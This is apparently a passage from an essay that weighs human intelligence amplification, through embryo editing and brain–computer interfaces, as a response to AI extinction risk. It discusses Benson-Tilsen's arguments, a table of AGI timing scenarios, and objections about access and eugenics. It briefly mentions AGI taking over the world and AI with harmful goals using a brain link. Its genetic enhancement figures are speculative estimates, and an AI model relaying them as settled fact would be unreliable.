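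He expects editing the genes of embryos, or of the cells that become them, to work best. Existing genetic scores explain about 12% of the variation in IQ, a correlation of roughly 0.35. If a laboratory could produce a cell ten standard deviations above average on such a score, the resulting child's expected IQ would be about 3.5 standard deviations, or some 50 points, above average. He guesses that one method, repeated rounds of selection among cells in culture, could do this for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work. The main thing missing is a way to set the chemical marks on an edited cell's DNA to the state needed for healthy development.

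Fifty points would take a child from 100 to 150. Reaching 205 would require better scores or exceptional parents. The estimate also extends a pattern found among ordinary genomes to genomes that nobody has ever had.

In November 2025 Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, explained why he expects such people to lower the risk from AI. One argument is the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would make the world safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so raising it probably helps. He also thinks that millions of geniuses curing diseases would remove much of the public excuse for building superhuman AI, and that AI developers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people plainly cleverer than they are.

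He listed objections to his own case in a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, published by March 2026, though he does not endorse them all. ("HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification.) The sequel has a good answer to the reversal test, which is that laws, customs and regulators have adapted to the present level of intelligence, even if that level is not ideal. A rapid change in either direction could disrupt them and make dangerous research harder to control.

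### Value drift in his account

Neither article discusses value drift at length. The overview uses it mainly to rank the methods, and puts brain emulation, a form of uploading, last. The structures below the cortex, which strongly influence what people care about, vary more in physiology than the cortex and would take more work to model. Researchers would also fill gaps in the model with whatever made it run, rather than what a human childhood would have put there. An emulation could therefore reason well but care about the wrong things. A child with edited genes would still have a living brain, an upbringing and a skull that limits the brain's growth.

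Benson-Tilsen also wants to stop at seven standard deviations, because going further would add risk for no necessary gain. This is the most practical answer any of the later writers gives to Vinge's worry about growing away from one's former self. But the limit may last only one generation. *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help*, his 2026 reply to the objection about timing, treats amplifying humans "enough" as an alternative to ever building an aligned AI, and suggests that the enhanced people might develop the next generation of enhancement themselves. If they did, the growth would resume and Vinge's worry would apply again.

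His definition of intelligence leaves out kindness. The sequel includes wisdom, empathy and good judgment among the abilities that amplification might raise, but admits that in practice people will raise what they can measure, which is IQ. It compares the result to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. This is a milder form of Vinge's fear of "fang and talon", because the child lacks the judgment to handle its strength but isn't vicious.

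### Merging with AI as a reason to start a company

The best-funded work on amplification comes from people who also build AI. Elon Musk founded Neuralink, whose implants let paralysed patients control computers, partly to help people keep up with AI. At the company's first public presentation, in July 2019, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough link to the brain would let them "go along for the ride". Moravec had told Vinge much the same on a river boat in 1982.

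Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, took a similar view in "The Merge", a 2017 blog post. He expected conflict between two species that both wanted to be dominant, and thought a merger of people and machines was probably the best case. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $250 million from investors including OpenAI. The company aims to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound, without putting electrodes into brain tissue. OpenAI explained its investment mainly by saying that such interfaces would give people a more natural way to use AI, which is a much weaker claim than the one Altman made in 2017.

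A fast connection would let people and machines exchange more information, but it would not change the machine's goals. A link into its users' brains would give an AI with harmful goals another way to pursue them, and people would be safe with an AI whose goals are good even without the link. Merging improves safety mainly when the AI has no firm goals of its own and serves as an extension of its user, as in Brin's picture, in which the organic part does the wanting. Musk and Altman would need to show that the AI they connect people to is of this kind.

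Present implants also carry far less information than speech. Benson-Tilsen, who favours amplification, dismisses brain–computer interfaces in his overview as "weaksauce". Nobody knows how to write a program that would turn a brain's signals into something useful for its thinking. He has more hope for linking brain tissue to brain tissue, because neurons already organise themselves around new connections. Even that would probably take more than a million channels to improve problem-solving much. Current implants have fewer than ten thousand, and current electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

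*We have to Upgrade*, an essay on an online forum, gives a different reason for supporting companies like Neuralink. It argues that even if people learn to control AI, terrible people will control some of it, so there is no good outcome unless humans become superintelligent too. The essay also warns against giving people such power without more wisdom. But terrible people could also buy a brain interface, and nothing in its design would make its users wiser.

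### Whether there is time

Embryos take about twenty years to become researchers, while AI systems improve month to month. In *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon*, Benson-Tilsen concedes that editing embryos is almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine capable of taking over the world, arrives within fifteen years. He does not think working on adults would be quicker, because each experiment on an adult brain might take months or years and yield a single data point, whereas genetics can draw on data from everyone already alive.

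He answers that it is worth making the world safe sooner, even if that still happens late. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, and enhanced people will make the world safe in year 50. If more money brought that date forward to year 40, the world would be saved in every case where AGI would have arrived between years 40 and 50. He calculated the gain for yearly chances of 5% and 10%. The last row extends the calculation to 20%.

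| Yearly chance of AGI | Even odds of AGI by | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | year 14 | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | year 7 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | year 4 | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.012 points |

One percentage point of extinction risk is a great deal, so the argument is stronger than it first sounds. But it weakens quickly as AGI gets closer, and the gain at 20% is only about one chance in 8,000. The figures also assume that the enhanced people succeed. If their chance of success is one in five, every number in the last column falls to a fifth of its value.

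The yearly chance of AGI may not be constant, and correcting for this helps Benson-Tilsen's case. Suppose someone is 80% sure that AGI will arrive within fifteen years, but thinks there is a 20% chance that current methods lack something essential, in which case the yearly chance is only 2%. Moving the rescue from year 50 to year 40 then removes about 1.6 percentage points of risk, nearly all of it from the scenario this person considers unlikely. So the case for enhancement depends less on when AGI will probably arrive than on how likely one thinks a long delay is.

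Benson-Tilsen gives two reasons to take it seriously. He argues that AI systems acquired most of their abilities by imitating human work and remain far behind people at producing new ideas. He also expects AI to do little to speed up the most important research, because writing code is not the bottleneck. Both reasons concern what AI can do now, so they weaken each time AI reaches a new result without a human example to copy.

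In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five or ten years. If that work began now, the first children would turn twenty between about 2051 and 2056. Another participant expected AGI in five to twenty years and superintelligence one to ten years after that, or between about 2032 and 2056. On those guesses, enhanced people would reach adulthood before superintelligence arrived only if enhancement developed quickly and AI developed slowly.

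For this reason both Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen want AI development halted first. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says that making people smarter than Einstein is no plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that enhanced researchers could not win a race against the AI industry and would need years or decades without such a race. Benson-Tilsen adds that a halt also needs enhancement, because a pause only postpones the danger unless people use it to find a lasting solution. If enhancement is the only such solution, hastening it by a year helps as much as prolonging the pause by a year.

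Vinge turned to amplification because he thought no ban could hold, whereas the later writers need a ban to hold for a generation before amplification can help. They can point out that training the largest AI systems now takes enormous data centres, which are easier to find than the scattered researchers Vinge had in mind. But Benson-Tilsen acknowledges in the sequel that theoretical work on AI needs little more than an ordinary computer and could continue through a ban.

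### Whether cleverer people would build AI sooner

That theoretical work is also what enhancement would speed up most. The sequel divides AI research into "Red" work, which scales up proven ideas with large amounts of money and hardware, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas. Enhanced people would help most where a lack of ideas limits progress, so they would advance Blue work more, and regulators can hardly detect that kind. Enhancement would help regulation much less, because regulation depends on explaining the danger, negotiating, and giving people time to change their minds, and most of the people involved would be unenhanced adults.

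Safety research might also gain less from amplification than AI development would. Developers can try many things in parallel, see what works and combine the results. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment research often advances by showing that a whole class of solutions fails, and that a newcomer has to understand most of those failures before contributing. A thousand moderately cleverer people would therefore help AI development more than safety research, which needs a few extraordinary people.

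His main reply, in the first article, is that cleverer people would see the danger. He argues that nearly all leaders of AI research want to live and would stop if they understood that they were building something lethal. A commenter on the sequel disagreed. Several million people alive today probably have IQs above 145, and almost none of them work on the risks of AI, even though the subject has become hard to miss. The commenter concluded that good strategic judgment has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Someone suggested in reply that such judgment requires both high intelligence and other, unknown traits, so raising IQ would still help people who have those traits.

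That may be true, but it makes the plan depend on chance and large numbers. If one brilliant person in a thousand has the other traits, society needs thousands of brilliant people to get a handful of wise ones, and the rest will work on whatever pays or interests them. Wei Dai has become more cautious for a similar reason. In his 2025 essay he credits much of his success to self-scepticism and independence from employers, and suspects that overconfidence can delay important ideas by decades, even among people much cleverer than him. He therefore thinks genetic enhancement may not be enough unless people also find ways to reduce such distortions.

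### Who would get it

Benson-Tilsen claims that enhancement strengthens democracy, but only "IF it is made widely available". He argues that most people do not want anyone to take reckless risks with AI, and that if everyone becomes more capable, the majority can restrain the few who would take them. If only a few have access, they may escape restraint. He considers choosing recipients by their morals unworkable and likely to cause justified conflict, so he assumes open access throughout the sequel. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on exactly this kind of selection for their research team, so the two proposals respond to Vinge's fear of an elite in incompatible ways.

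Access for everyone would come slowly in any case. Embryo editing can't enhance adults already alive, and at around $100,000 per child, most parents couldn't afford it. Benson-Tilsen expects the price to fall because the same techniques prevent disease, which many more parents want, and because fertility clinics already have millions of customers. By his rough figures, about 45% of the public accept using such techniques to prevent disease, and 30% accept using them to raise intelligence.

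His March 2026 appeal for funding, *New cause area*, drew a sharper objection. One commenter argued that inventors do not control how society uses their inventions, and that groups which regard others as genetically inferior have usually mistreated them. In the commenter's example, if Bulgaria adopted enhancement and Romania banned it, Bulgarians would come to look down on Romanians. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary so much, and overlap so much with everyone else, that no clear line would separate the two groups. That is plausible for a gain of ten points, but much less so for people seven standard deviations above the average, whom nobody could mistake for the general population.

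Others objected that the proposal is eugenics, whatever its author intends, and that discussing it drives people away. He answered that he opposes any pressure on who has children and wants only to offer parents a choice. But he concedes in his sequel that the parents and governments who choose enhancement first may be unusually reckless, or eager to enlist the children in their own causes.

Another commenter on the appeal came closest to Vinge's oldest doubt, writing that enhanced humans might be more dangerous than a badly designed AI because tribal feeling and bias drive them. The commenter proposed that any free programme offer greater intelligence only to people who also accept an improvement in character. Vinge never suggested this condition, though it directly addresses the "bloody baggage". It would require reliable measures of character, which do not exist, and somebody would have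 to decide what counts as an improvement. A participant in the discussion of Wei Dai's essay favours research on measuring personality, but reported a worry that an oppressive government could use the same tools to select for obedience.
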